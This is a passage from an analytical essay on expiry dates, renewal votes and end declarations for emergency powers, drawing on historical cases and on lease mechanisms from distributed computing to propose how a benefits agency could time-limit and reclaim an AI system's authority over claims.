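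The third premise, that the people deciding on renewal will judge its merits, is probably the weakest. Kysar (2011) argues that expiry dates tend not to give lawmakers better information or more flexibility. Interest can also fade. Only thirteen members of the House of Commons attended the first renewal debate on Britain's Prevention of Terrorism Act 2005, according to PSA Parliaments' *Sunset clauses in anti-terrorism laws* (2016). However, Lauenroth (2025), in *Sunset Provisions in National Security Legislation*, argues that expiry dates improve deliberation, citing the US Congress's repeated votes on a foreign surveillance power.

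Even careful reviewers may decide whether to renew a power based on what would replace it rather than on the power's own merits. *The Pivotal Politics of Temporary Legislation* models the renewal process and concludes that the outcome depends on the permanent policy that would return after a lapse, and on whether key legislators find that policy acceptable. When an AI delegation lapses, the agency goes back to human service, so the board of an agency that has lost caseworkers may renew even a poor system.

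The last premise, that the institution can bear a lapse, also depends on staffing, but a gradual lapse can reduce the staff needed. For example, a missed renewal might leave the system free to approve claims for another 30 days but send every refusal to a caseworker. If the system would refuse one claim in ten, caseworkers would receive 4,000 of the 40,000 daily claims, which 250 of them can handle.

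#### The price of a promised date

An expiry date can also make a sweeping measure easier to pass. Legislatures make laws temporary partly to reduce opposition, according to *Short-to medium-term residual effects*, a chapter in *Law and the Limits of Government*. Prospect's *Coronavirus and parliament* (2020) adds that supporters may then try to remove the date. The Republicans who backed the 2001 US tax cuts accepted a 2010 expiry date but soon campaigned to make the cuts permanent.

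Opponents who rely on an expiry date may also scrutinise the measure less. AUSPUBLAW's *The Dangers of Sunsets in National Security* (2016) recounts that a 2002 Australian bill on questioning and detention would have applied to children as young as ten and allowed indefinite detention in rolling two-day periods. Long debate and several committee inquiries partly removed those provisions. If members had accepted the original bill because it would expire in a few years, the expiry date would have done more harm than good.

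A promised expiry date can increase a measure's expected time in force by making it more likely to pass. Suppose an open-ended measure has a 40 percent chance of passing and would last ten years, so its expected time in force is four years. If an expiry date raises the chance to 80 percent, the measure must last less than five years on average once passed for the date to reduce the expected time in force. A two-year term with routine renewals might last longer than that.

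### What repeated votes achieve

If each renewal passes with probability 0.95, independently of the others, a power survives ten annual renewals with probability 0.95¹⁰, or 60 percent. With monthly votes, the same ten years contain 120 renewals, and the power survives them all with probability 0.95¹²⁰, or 0.2 percent. On average it lasts 20 terms, or 20 years with annual votes and 20 months with monthly ones.

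Real votes are not independent, because mostly the same people decide each time on much the same evidence. Suppose that 95 of 100 agencies have boards that always renew and five have boards that refuse at the first opportunity. The first vote still passes 95 percent of the time. But the boards that renew then also renew at each of the next 119 votes, so monthly voting ends no more delegations than a single vote would.

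Each renewal can also make the next one more likely, because refusing becomes harder as caseworkers leave. If the chance of refusal starts at 5 percent and halves with every annual vote, the power survives ten renewals about 90 percent of the time, and further votes hardly change that figure.

Holding votes more often can itself make each vote less likely to end in refusal. A month brings little new evidence, and members who approved the delegation four weeks ago have to explain why they changed their minds. If familiarity raises the pass rate from 95 to 99.6 percent, 120 monthly votes are no more likely to end the delegation than ten annual ones. Prospect notes that British renewal debates often last only an hour and a half, and busy members would probably give a monthly vote less time.

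Very long terms also let a bad system run for years between votes. Ackerman wants frequent votes because they mark the emergency as provisional, but he worries that repeated approval will make it seem normal. He therefore proposes that each of the early renewals require a larger majority than the last. An agency could get a similar effect by requiring new evidence for each renewal, such as a comparison between the system's decisions and those of caseworkers.

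### Software permissions that expire

If an expiry date exists only on paper, somebody has to enforce it. Engineers can instead build the date into the AI system's permissions, so that the system loses access when the term ends unless a person signs a renewal. This design is modeled on the lease in distributed computing, where many machines share work over a network. In *Leases*, Gray and Cheriton (1989) proposed leases to keep copies of files consistent, and defined a lease as a contract that gives its holder specified rights over property for a limited period.

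In their example, a workstation fetches a program from a central server with a lease of ten seconds. During that time, the workstation can use its copy without asking the server, and the server won't let anyone change the program without the workstation's approval. Once the lease expires, the workstation has to check with the server before using the copy again. If the workstation crashes or the network fails, the server waits until the lease expires and then allows the change. The workstation's right to use its copy without checking therefore ends even if neither machine can reach the other, whereas a stop order has to arrive to take effect.

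Short leases reduce the delay after a failure but require more renewals. Gray and Cheriton calculate renewal traffic as 2NR/(1 + Rt) messages per second, where N is the number of workstations, R is how many times per second each one reads the file, and t is the length of the lease in seconds. At their measured rate of 0.864 reads per second, a ten-second lease cuts this traffic to about a tenth of what it would be if workstations checked before every read. Total traffic at the server was then only 4.5 percent higher than with a lease that never expired, so a longer lease would have saved little more.

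The main burden of renewing an AI delegation is human time. Suppose that before each renewal, the benefits agency's caseworkers decide 200 of the system's claims again. At 24 minutes per claim, this takes 80 hours, or one day's work for ten people. If the agency has 250 staff, a monthly check takes a negligible share of their time, a daily check occupies 4 percent of them, and an hourly check around the clock would occupy 240 of them.

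Engineers have found ways to renew leases with less overhead. Burns, Rees and Long (2001), in *An Analytical Study of Opportunistic Lease Renewal*, presented a method that allowed leases to be 50 times shorter when renewals took up 1 percent of network traffic. The agency could do something similar by checking a few claims every day, so that the evidence is ready when a renewal is due. But it should not automate the signature. Computers normally renew leases without human involvement, and a script that renewed the AI system's permission every night would be no better than a contract that renews automatically.

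#### What has to happen at the lapse

When the permission expires, the AI system must stop taking new claims and stop deciding open ones. It must hand over the open files in a form caseworkers can use, and new claims must go straight to the caseworkers' queue. It must also leave readable records, because somebody will have to explain its earlier decisions. The system must have no means of extending its own term.

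Timing is difficult because the clocks on two machines may disagree. Gray and Cheriton have the holder treat its lease as slightly shorter than the server does, subtracting the time a message takes and an allowance for clock error. *Lease Mechanisms in Distributed Systems*, Singh's tutorial for engineers, covers another protection, the fencing token. Each new grant carries a higher number than the last, and the receiving system rejects any instruction with an old number. In the benefits agency, the payment system could use these numbers to refuse decisions made under a permission that a newer one has replaced.

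#### Why operators lengthen the terms

In a crisis, the people running the system have a strong reason to want permissions that last longer. If the responsible official misses one renewal signature in a hundred, a permission renewed daily lapses by accident three or four times a year, but one renewed monthly lapses only about once in eight years. Everyone notices when a lapse leaves a day of claims undecided, but the harm from leaving a faulty system unreviewed for longer may take months to appear.

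Something similar happened for technical reasons in the Andrew file system, which Carnegie Mellon University developed in the 1980s. Gray and Cheriton report that the prototype checked every access with the server, effectively a lease of zero seconds, and that the revised version effectively used an infinite lease. The change made the system more efficient, but it could no longer guarantee consistent files after a communications failure.

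An agency can prevent most accidental lapses without lengthening the term by authorising several people to sign renewals and warning them a few days before the delegation expires. The rule that created the delegation should set the maximum term, so that operators cannot change it during an emergency.

### Article 46 of the EU AI Act

The AI Act normally requires a high-risk AI system to go through a conformity assessment, which checks whether it meets the Act's requirements, before anyone sells or uses it. Article 46 makes an exception for emergencies (Future of Life Institute, *Article 46*). It lets a national market surveillance authority, which polices products on sale, authorise a specific system for a limited period while the assessment is under way. The authority must have an exceptional reason concerning public security, life and health, the environment, or key industrial and infrastructural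 assets.

The regulator must first conclude that the system meets the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, so the exception waives only the formal assessment. The regulator then informs the Commission and the other member states. If nobody objects within 15 calendar days, the authorisation counts as justified. If anyone objects, the Commission consults those involved and can require the regulator to withdraw the authorisation.

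In urgent cases, police and civil protection authorities may start using a system without authorisation, provided they request it during or after the use without undue delay. If the regulator refuses, they must stop immediately and discard all the system's results and outputs. This is unusually strict for a rule about what happens when authority lapses. It would work for a list of possible suspects that the police had not yet acted on, but an evacuation is harder to undo once people have left their homes.

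Article 46's one clear strength as an expiry clause is that someone other than the user normally grants the permission. But it sets no maximum number of days and requires no renewal vote. The authorisation's length is tied to the assessment, which the parties must complete without undue delay. If the system passes, the institution can keep using it indefinitely. Article 46 therefore limits how long an institution may use an unassessed system, but does not require it to return any work to people or to keep enough staff to do so.

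Article 46 of the EU AI Act has applied since August 2, 2026, which is still the Act's general date of application in the consolidated text reproduced in EdLaw's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*. The amending law of July 2026 postponed Sections 1 to 3 of the chapter on high-risk systems, but Article 46 is in Section 5, as Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 6 — 49)* shows. The law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* also concludes that obligations the amendments do not specifically address keep their original dates.

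For now, though, the exception has almost nothing to apply to, because the EU has postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk and the requirements those systems must meet. These take effect on December 2, 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, including deciding who is eligible for public benefits, and on August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) cites late technical standards and delays in setting up national oversight as the reasons for the postponement.

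A benefits agency that adopted an AI system in a crisis today would not need Article 46. Under the transitional rules, high-risk systems that are intended for public authorities and in service before the new requirements begin have until August 2, 2030 to comply, unless their design changes significantly in the meantime. A system introduced as an emergency measure in December 2026 could therefore run for more than three and a half years before the Act required an assessment.

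## What expiry clauses have done in practice

Governments have long put expiry dates on emergency powers. Presidents and parliaments have renewed some for decades, moved others into permanent law, and let a few lapse. Some lapses changed little, because older permissions stayed valid or officials used another law.

### Renewal as routine

Congress passed the US National Emergencies Act in 1976 in response to emergencies that nobody had ended. A Senate committee formed in 1973 found four still in force, including Franklin Roosevelt's bank emergency of 1933, as Little recounts for History.com. It also found more than 470 emergency powers across federal law, according to The Preamble's *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting* (2025). The Act ended the four emergencies and limited each new one to a year unless the president renews it.

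The oldest emergency still running is the one Jimmy Carter declared on November 14, 1979, after Iranian militants took hostages at the US embassy in Tehran. Every president since has renewed it. The White House's *Continuation of the National Emergency with Respect to Iran* (2026) extended it on November 3 for another year. Its one-sentence justification is that relations with Iran have not returned to normal and that the two countries are still carrying out their 1981 agreements. The first claim is hard to dispute, since the United States was at war with Iran earlier in 2026, but the hostage crisis that prompted the declaration ended in January 1981. Donald Trump also renewed the emergency that followed the September 11 attacks, its 25th annual renewal in a row, according to Zhang's *Trump Renews Post-9/11 National Emergency for 25th Year in a Row* (2026).

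*Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act*, a list kept by the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, contains 91 declarations up to June 24, 2026. According to its notes, 47 were in force on that date, and another six are unclear because the list shows neither a renewal nor an end. The number in force has barely changed since 2025, when The Preamble counted 48.

The remaining 38 emergencies are over. Presidents revoked 32 of them and Congress ended one. Five appear to have run out because no president renewed them, which means automatic expiry ended about one in 18 of all the emergencies. One of the five, an emergency from 2000 that blocked certain Russian property, expired in June 2013, but this made no practical difference because Barack Obama had declared a new emergency covering the same property a year earlier.

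An emergency can even lapse without anyone acting on the lapse. In the Brennan Center's reading, a separate Iran emergency from 1995 technically lapsed for two months in early 2018, because it was renewed in mid-January 2017 and not again until mid-March 2018. The late notice continued the emergency as though it had never stopped.

Emergencies declared since 2000 have also lasted longer than earlier ones. The table, compiled from the same list, shows how many were still in force ten years after they were declared.

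| Declared | Number of declarations | Lasted at least ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 1979 to 1999 | 28 | 11 (39%) |
| 2000 to 2009 | 17 | 14 (82%) |
| 2010 to 2015 | 11 | 9 (82%) |

The first row somewhat understates how long early emergencies lasted, since presidents replaced four of the short ones with a successor. Without those four, the share rises to 46 percent.

An emergency that has lasted for years may still be justified. Most of the declarations impose sanctions on foreign governments, companies or individuals, and a president may have good reasons for keeping sanctions on North Korea for 18 years. But the yearly renewal does little to make a president give those reasons. *One Emergency After Another* (Diamond, 2026) reports that Trump extended his "National Energy Emergency" for a second year in January 2026 without any additional explanation.

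#### Why Congress rarely ends an emergency

The National Emergencies Act originally allowed Congress to end an emergency by a majority vote in both chambers, without the president's signature. In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled that Congress could not use such votes to override the executive. A resolution to end an emergency now goes to the president, who can veto it, and overriding the veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

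In February 2019, Trump declared an emergency to pay for a wall on the Mexican border. The House voted 245 to 182 to end it, and the Senate voted 59 to 41. Trump vetoed the resolution, and the House's attempt to override him got 248 votes when it needed 286. The emergency lasted until Trump lost the 2020 election and Joe Biden took office and ended it on January 20, 2021, five days after Trump had renewed it. Trump won the 2024 election and declared the emergency again on the day he returned to office in 2025.

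The only emergency that Congress has ended is the Covid-19 emergency, in April 2023. Biden signed the resolution, and his administration had already planned to end the emergency a month later.

Members of Congress can force a vote on ending an emergency because the Act sets deadlines. A House committee has 15 calendar days to report a resolution, and the full House must then vote within three. In March 2025 the House majority kept these deadlines from arriving for the emergencies behind Trump's tariffs on Canada, Mexico and China, by adopting a rule that no remaining day of that year's session counted as a calendar day for such resolutions. The Act also requires Congress to consider every six months whether each emergency should continue. Congress has almost never done so, The Preamble reports, and there is no consequence when it doesn't.

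Congress could change this because, as Goitein noted in *The Dangers and Limits of Government by Emergency Rule* (2025), it is the main source of the president's emergency powers. The ARTICLE ONE Act would end every emergency after 30 days unless Congress voted to extend it. A House committee approved the bill unanimously in 2024, but the full House never voted on it. After the November 2026 elections, Somin, in *How Congress Should Constrain Emergency Powers* (2026), urged Congress to use the opportunity to start limiting these powers. While Trump is president, any such bill would probably need enough votes to override a veto.

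#### Israel since 1948

Israel's state of emergency shows that requiring a legislature to vote on renewal is not enough to prevent routine renewal. The provisional legislature declared the emergency on May 19, 1948, five days after independence and during a war. The declaration had no end date for almost half a century. A constitutional law that took effect in 1996 limited each declaration to one year and gave the parliament, the Knesset, the power to renew it. The Knesset has kept renewing it since.

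The real wars and attacks Israel has faced throughout this time are only part of the explanation. Some of its ordinary laws, including one on detention without trial and another on the supply and price of goods, apply only during a state of emergency, so they would lose their force at once if the Knesset let the emergency lapse. In 1999 a civil rights group asked the Supreme Court to end the emergency. The court dismissed the case in 2012, by which time the government had spent years trying to detach laws from the emergency.

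An institution can get into the same position with an AI system if it writes new procedures that assume the system is running. Each procedure becomes another reason to renew the delegation, even if no one still believes there is a crisis.

### Temporary powers made permanent

Northern Ireland's parliament passed the Civil Authorities (Special Powers) Act in April 1922, during the severe violence that followed the partition of Ireland. The Act let the minister of home affairs ban meetings, impose curfews and detain people without trial. It was to last one year, but parliament renewed it annually until 1928, then extended it for five years, and made it permanent in 1933.

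The violence had fallen sharply well before then, but the same party controlled every renewal. Unionists won 40 of the 52 seats at the first election in 1921, enough to meet all of Ackerman's rising thresholds except the last, 80 percent. The people most exposed to the powers were largely Catholics who supported Irish nationalist parties, which had no prospect of defeating a renewal.

In August 1971, nearly 50 years after the Act passed, the government used its detention power to arrest more than 300 people on the first day of a mass operation. The British Parliament repealed the Act in 1973 and replaced it with another emergency law.

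France declared a state of emergency after the Paris attacks of November 13, 2015. Under a 1955 law, the cabinet could declare one for only 12 days, and each extension required an act of parliament. The National Assembly approved the first extension by 551 votes to 6. Parliament extended the emergency six times in all, and it ended on November 1, 2017, after almost two years.

By then, President Emmanuel Macron had signed a counter-terrorism law, on October 30, 2017, that made versions of the main emergency measures available at any time. Officials could close places of worship, set up security zones, restrict a suspect's movements and search homes. The law softened some of these measures. For example, a judge had to authorise each home search beforehand, which the emergency rules had not required.

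These four measures had their own expiry date at the end of 2020. Parliament postponed that date to July 2021 and then made the measures permanent. Much of what the state of emergency allowed therefore remained in force after the emergency itself ended on schedule.

French legislators did debate the measures, add safeguards and choose to keep them. That is better than letting the measures continue without a decision, and it resembles an agency's decision to keep an AI system after properly comparing it with its caseworkers. But the 2017 debate took place during the emergency, and the government presented the law as the way to end it. Legislators were choosing between permanent measures and a longer emergency, so their vote doesn't show whether they would have adopted the measures in calm times.

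### Powers that did lapse

The UK's Coronavirus Act 2020 is one of the better examples of a large emergency law that mostly ended when it should. Parliament passed it in March 2020 with a two-year limit. The House of Commons also had to vote every six months on whether the temporary provisions should continue. If it voted no, ministers had to make them expire within 21 days.

The Commons approved every renewal, the first by 330 votes to 24, the second by 484 to 76, and the last without counting votes. Ministers ended some provisions early, and most of the rest expired in March 2022. A few rules on courts and inquests ran for up to six more months, and Parliament made some changes permanent, such as wider use of video links in court.

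The government had little reason to fight for the 2020 Act by then. England's lockdowns had been imposed mainly through regulations under the Public Health (Control of Disease) Act 1984, which is permanent, so ministers could let the 2020 Act expire and still have the older law for the next epidemic. Some of the 2020 Act's harshest powers had also proved of little use. The Crown Prosecution Service reviewed the first 44 cases charged under it and found that every charge was wrong.

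Section 215 of the USA Patriot Act lapsed in March 2020, although most members of Congress wanted to keep it. The section let the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) obtain business records for intelligence investigations with an order from a special court. Congress passed it in 2001 and renewed it several times. The House passed another renewal days before the deadline and the Senate passed a different version in May, but Trump threatened a veto and the two chambers never agreed on a text.

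The FBI could manage without section 215. It went back to a narrower records power from before 2001 and could still use subpoenas. The best-known programme under section 215, which collected Americans' telephone records in bulk, had ended in 2015, and the National Security Agency had already shut down its more limited successor. A federal oversight board found that the successor had cost $100 million over four years and had given the FBI new information only twice.

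Even this lapse was incomplete. The law let the FBI keep using section 215 in any intelligence investigation that had begun before the expiry date, and set no deadline for ending those investigations.

### Expiry with a tail

A tail is the period after a power expires in which permissions granted under it remain valid. The best current example is Section 702 of the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which lets intelligence agencies require American communications companies to hand over the messages and calls of foreigners abroad. A special court reviews the government's procedures and can approve surveillance under them for up to a year, without a separate order for each target.

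Congress enacted Section 702 in 2008 with an automatic repeal date, and each renewal set a new one, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act*. The 2024 renewal ran until April 20, 2026. Congress then passed short extensions while it sought agreement on a longer one, as EFF (2026) complained in the week of the last deadline.

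On June 11 the House voted on one more short extension, according to Roll Call's *House vote puts surveillance authority on path to lapse* (2026). Passage required two-thirds of the 416 votes cast, or 278. *House Rejects Bill To Renew Warrantless Spy Powers* (2026) reports that 198 members voted for it and 218, including 19 Republicans, voted against. One of the 19, Thomas Massie, wanted the law to require a warrant before officials search the collected data for Americans' communications. Democrats had a further reason to vote against it, having opposed an extension since Trump chose Bill Pulte to oversee the intelligence agencies, according to CBS News' *A key spy authority, Section 702, is expiring* (2026).

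The surveillance authority in FISA Section 702 lapsed at the end of June 12 for the first time since 2008, Michigan Public (2026) reported. But in March the surveillance court had approved another year of collection. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that any order, authorisation or directive already in effect continues until its own expiry date. Companies still have to comply, and the court can hold them in contempt if they disobey its orders. The court interpreted a similar clause the same way in 2008, after an earlier surveillance law expired.

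*The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) reports the Brennan Center's calculation that collection can continue until March 17, 2027, which is 278 days after the lapse. Because the court approves procedures rather than a list of individuals, the government can do more in that time than finish open cases.

The tail gave the agencies nine months to prepare for the loss and Congress the same time to find a compromise, but it also made the vote on June 11 less consequential. The privacy group EPIC wrote in *FISA Section 702 Almost Certain to Expire After House Votes Against Extension* (2026) that surveillance would continue whatever Congress did. Members could vote no without having to answer for an immediate gap in intelligence, but voting no could not stop the collection.

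Once the tail ends, the agencies will generally need an individual court order for each target, with evidence that the target is a foreign power or its agent. This older procedure is still law, but it was not designed for the 349,823 targets the agencies had in 2025. Even if each application took a lawyer only an hour, applying for all of them would take 175 lawyers a year, and many targets would probably not meet the standard.

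Section 702 was still lapsed as of December 4, 2026, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute*. In November the attorney general and two intelligence chiefs asked Congress to restore it. Senator Mike Rounds hopes to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes, before the new Congress meets in January, according to Baratta's *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (2026). Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee and a supporter of the programme, also wants to act before then because he expects the next Congress to pass a very different version. More than 25 civil society groups oppose using the defence bill to restore Section 702, and the negotiators had not decided whether to do so by November 18.

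If Congress restores Section 702 before March, its expiry will not have interrupted collection for a day. The repeated deadlines have still had some effect, since an expiry date can narrow a power without ending it. Congressional Research Service analysts observe that Congress has made most of its changes to the law when renewing it. The 2024 renewal wrote into law the FBI's internal rules for approving searches for Americans' communications, and by the FBI's count those searches fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 7,413 in 2025. The renewal can't explain the whole drop, because the FBI already had such rules.

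### Another law in reserve

South Africa requires a 60 percent vote for later extensions of a state of emergency, which makes a long one hard to sustain. The African National Congress won 230 of the 400 seats in 2019, so by mid-2020 it would have needed at least ten votes from other parties to extend one again.

On March 15, 2020, South Africa's government declared a national state of disaster under the Disaster Management Act, an ordinary statute from 2002. Such a declaration lapses after three months, but a minister can extend it for a month at a time by publishing a notice, with no vote in parliament. The minister did this more than 20 times, and the state of disaster lasted 750 days, until April 4, 2022.

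The government had a reasonable defence for using this law. Disaster laws exist for events like epidemics, and a state of disaster, unlike a state of emergency, does not let the government suspend constitutional rights. Courts could therefore test the lockdown rules against the full bill of rights. The government may not have been trying to avoid the 60 percent vote. But the supermajority requirement had no effect on the country's longest and broadest use of emergency powers since apartheid, because it applied only to states of emergency.

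South Africa was not unusual in this. Lex-Atlas' *Emergency Powers Dataset* (2023) covers 47 jurisdictions, 14 of which did not declare a Covid-19 emergency at the national level. Of the 33 that did, 19 relied only on a statute, five only on the constitution, and nine on both. Governments often had good reasons to use a statute, but a strict limit in a constitution may not apply to the emergencies that actually occur.

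American presidents have used the National Emergencies Act itself to get around an expiry clause. The law behind US export controls had an expiry date, and Congress repeatedly let it lapse. Presidents then declared a national emergency and used emergency powers to keep the controls in force, so the controls continued for decades even though the expiry clause worked exactly as written. The Brennan Center's list contains six such declarations between 1983 and 2001. The last was still in force in June 2026, although Congress had passed a permanent export control law in 2018.

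Something similar could happen with Section 702. A week before it lapsed, Senators Tom Cotton and Chuck Grassley asked Secretary of State Marco Rubio to have the intelligence agencies look for other ways to collect the same information and, if necessary, draft an executive order to fill the gap.

### How common is failure?

These cases are famous largely because something went wrong or nearly did. Few people write about a temporary power that expires quietly. Suppose 90 of 100 temporary powers end on time and 10 persist. If scholars study eight of the 10 failures but only two of the 90 successes, 80 percent of the published cases will be failures, although the true failure rate is 10 percent.

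Counting the emergencies in force on a given date is similarly misleading. Carter's Iran emergency has appeared in every such count since 1979, but most counts would miss the one George W. Bush declared after Hurricane Katrina, which lasted only from September 8 to November 3, 2005. The table above avoids this problem by following all declarations from their start, but it covers only one country and mostly one kind of power.

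Lex-Atlas, which has a broader sample, found that most emergency declarations during the pandemic had automatic expiry terms, as did a large majority of the laws passed specifically for Covid-19. Terms ranged from 15 days in Portugal to six months in Finland, while Brazil tied its declaration to the World Health Organization's. Swiney's 2020 review agrees with this and also found that governments readily extended their orders. But neither source measures how often the powers ended once the danger had passed.

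Some of the best-known pandemic powers had ended by the middle of 2023, including the US emergency, South Africa's state of disaster, France's health emergency and nearly all of the UK's Coronavirus Act. The early extensions were therefore a poor guide to whether governments would keep the powers permanently. It is harder to say how much the expiry dates contributed, because the pandemic was also receding, the measures were expensive and voters were tired of them.

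*Emergencies: on the misuse of government powers* (2022), by the economists Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt, compares emergency rules across many countries and reports that about nine in ten constitutions contain them. After natural disasters, basic rights suffered more in countries where an emergency was easier to declare. Countries whose rules gave the executive more advantages also had more deaths, even after adjusting for the severity of the disaster. Bjørnskov and Voigt suggest that governments use disasters as a pretext to gain power. But a government that writes itself generous emergency rules may also be worse at disaster relief for other reasons, so the correlation does not show that the rules caused the deaths. The findings concern the whole design of emergency constitutions, so they are limited evidence about expiry clauses in particular.

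The record can also make expiry look more successful than it is. A database that noted only whether a measure ended would count France's state of emergency and the US export control law as successes. To detect substitution, researchers have to track what officials can do under each law, and few datasets attempt this.

### Why some powers ended

US presidents renew almost every national emergency they inherit, as one would expect when the person who uses a power also decides whether it continues. But emergency powers also survived in Israel, Northern Ireland and France, where legislatures voted on whether to continue them. A separate vote matters only if the people voting might refuse. In Northern Ireland one party was certain to win every vote, and in Israel refusal would have disabled other laws.

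American surveillance powers have lapsed because members of Congress disagreed about the terms of renewal, not because they concluded that the danger was over. Most members wanted the powers to continue in some form, but enough of them preferred a lapse to the version on offer. Expiry let a minority end the powers, since under an open-ended law the same disagreement would have left them in place. But the result depends on politics, and expiry could equally end a power that is still needed.

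Whether a government gives up an expiring power seems to depend most on whether it has a tolerable fallback. The British government could give up the Coronavirus Act because it had the 1984 Act, and the FBI could manage without section 215. Section 702 has lapsed, but only with a provision that lets activity under it continue for nine months, and the agencies are pressing Congress to restore it before that period ends. There are few cases, and officials may exaggerate how badly they need a power. Still, none of these cases shows a government peacefully giving up a power that it used heavily and could not replace.

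A fallback power can either return an institution to its normal authority or let it get around the time limit. The FBI's older records power was narrower than section 215, so falling back on it reduced what the bureau could do. South Africa's disaster law, by contrast, let a minister keep issuing restrictions without a parliamentary vote. An institution that wants expiry to limit authority has to permit the first kind of fallback and block the second.

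### What carries over to AI

The benefits agency could apply the most useful lessons from this record fairly easily. Its board, not the managers who run the AI system, should vote on renewal. The expiry rule should also limit what software may do instead of naming a product or contract. If it bars all software from refusing claims without a caseworker's decision after the expiry date, the agency can't avoid it by buying another model, as the Pentagon did when it replaced Claude. The rule also has to cover the agency's ordinary purchasing, or a manager could use that purchasing to get around it, as South Africa's government used its disaster law.

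Tails, the periods when authority continues after its expiry date, need a firm limit. Suppose the board's permission ends in June, but a one-year service order that a department signed in March is still valid. If 5,000 claims arrive each working day, a tail as long as Section 702's 278 days would let the system decide almost a million more. The agency can prevent this by providing that no contract or software permission outlasts the board's permission. A short period for finishing open files is still sensible, and the 21 days in the Coronavirus Act are a better model.

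The comparison is weaker for what happens after a lapse. When a surveillance law expires, the older law automatically applies again and is as usable as before. The caseworkers' skills don't return automatically when a delegation ends. An agency can lose its fallback during the delegation without changing any rules, whereas a government usually has to repeal an old law to be rid of it.

An AI delegation may also face weaker opposition than Section 702, which has lapsed because civil liberties groups and members of both parties fought its renewal for years. A system that pays most claims within an hour will have many satisfied users, and the people it wrongly refuses may not know that software made the mistake. Unless somebody publishes the system's error rate before each vote, the board may hear only from managers and suppliers who want to keep the system.

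Emergency laws also provide very little evidence about handing back large volumes of work. Officials have less to do when a sanctions programme ends, whereas ending the AI delegation gives the agency's caseworkers thousands of claims to decide every day. Even a well-written expiry clause cannot ensure that enough caseworkers remain to decide them.

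## Who declares that the emergency is over

An expiry clause ends a power on a fixed date, whereas an end declaration ends it when the facts change. Suppose the benefits agency gives its AI system authority to decide claims for twelve months, and claims fall back to 5,000 a day after five months. With only an expiry date, the system goes on deciding claims for seven months after the reason for the delegation has gone. If claims instead stay at 40,000 a day for fourteen months, the delegation expires two months too early unless the board renews it.

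An end declaration can fit the length of a crisis better, but the power continues if nobody declares the end. So somebody needs a duty to examine the facts at set intervals, and the institution has to define the end beforehand. The benefits agency could define it as new claims averaging no more than 5,000 a day for four weeks, which anyone with the figures can check, whereas "a return to normal" is too vague.

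Courts, expert committees, ministers acting on advice and the officials who hold the emergency powers have all been responsible for deciding when an emergency is over, and some systems have used numerical formulas. These methods differ in how independent they are, how fast they work, what information they use and whether the result is binding.

### Courts

Washington's population grew quickly during the First World War, and in 1919 Congress gave a commission the power, for two years, to reduce rents in the city. Congress extended the law twice, the second time by declaring on May 22, 1922, that the housing emergency still existed. That August the commission cut rents at the Chastleton apartment house. The owners sued, arguing that the emergency was over.

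The U.S. Supreme Court ruled on *Chastleton Corporation v. Sinclair* in April 1924. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that judges owe respect to a legislature's declaration about present facts, but that a court "is not at liberty to shut its eyes to an obvious mistake." Because a declaration about the future is only a prediction, a law that depends on an emergency may stop operating when the emergency ends, even if it was valid when it passed.

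Holmes observed that the government now needed far fewer workers in Washington and that new building might have made homes easier to find. He wrote that, on the facts the justices already knew, they would have to say the law no longer operated. But the rent order dated from 1922, so they sent the case back to the trial court to find out what conditions had been like then.

Congress did not accept this. A week later, a bill in the Congressional Record (1924) declared that the emergency still existed and proposed extending the law to May 1926. Congress extended it to May 1925 instead. In *Peck v. Fink* (1924), the D.C. Circuit considered a rent order that the commission had issued eleven days after Holmes's opinion. The court held that the new extension had no constitutional basis because the Supreme Court had already found the emergency over. It warned that Congress could otherwise keep extending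 a temporary law until it became permanent.

The rent cases are a rare example of judges ending an emergency that a legislature wanted to continue. They were also slow. The Supreme Court ruled more than 20 months after the rent order, when the law was a month from expiring.

#### Canada's nine-day emergency

In February 2022, protesters against Canada's pandemic rules blockaded border crossings and brought hundreds of vehicles into Ottawa. On February 14 the federal government used the Emergencies Act for the first time. It prohibited some assemblies and required banks to freeze the accounts of designated people. It revoked the emergency declaration nine days later.

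The Federal Court ruled in January 2024 that the declaration had been unreasonable, and the Federal Court of Appeal (2026) agreed on January 16, 2026. It held that the government had not shown reasonable grounds to believe that a national emergency existed as the Act defines it, or that existing laws could not deal with the protests. The Supreme Court of Canada agreed on October 22 to hear the government's appeal. The timetable in the Supreme Court of Canada's *Attorney General of Canada, et al. v. Canadian Civil Liberties Association* (2026) runs to May 10, 2027, and no hearing date has been set. The final ruling will therefore come more than five years after the nine-day emergency.

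These courts considered whether the emergency should have been declared, and it was already over when they ruled. Their rulings can still restrain future governments that consider using the Act. The government objects that the judges engaged in "second-guessing with the benefit of 20/20 hindsight," according to The Canadian Press' *Lower courts' reasoning 'neuters' Emergencies Act, government tells Supreme Court* (2026). The complaint has some force, because Paul Rouleau, the judge who led the public inquiry that the Act requires, concluded in February 2023 that the government had met the legal threshold, though he added that reasonable people could disagree. If careful reviewers disagree about whether an emergency should have begun, they may also disagree about whether it has ended, unless the law gives them something definite to measure.

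#### The tariff ruling that left the emergencies standing

A court can also remove a power without ending the emergency used to justify it. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets the US president impose economic measures after declaring a national emergency. In 2025, Donald Trump declared emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits and used the Act to impose tariffs. On February 20, 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court held 6–3 in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* that the Act does not authorise tariffs. The Court did not rule on whether either emergency was real.

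Trump's order of the same day, *Ending Certain Tariff Actions*, stopped the tariffs that rested on nine earlier orders, but it stated that the national emergencies in those orders "remain in effect." Other measures under those emergencies could continue.

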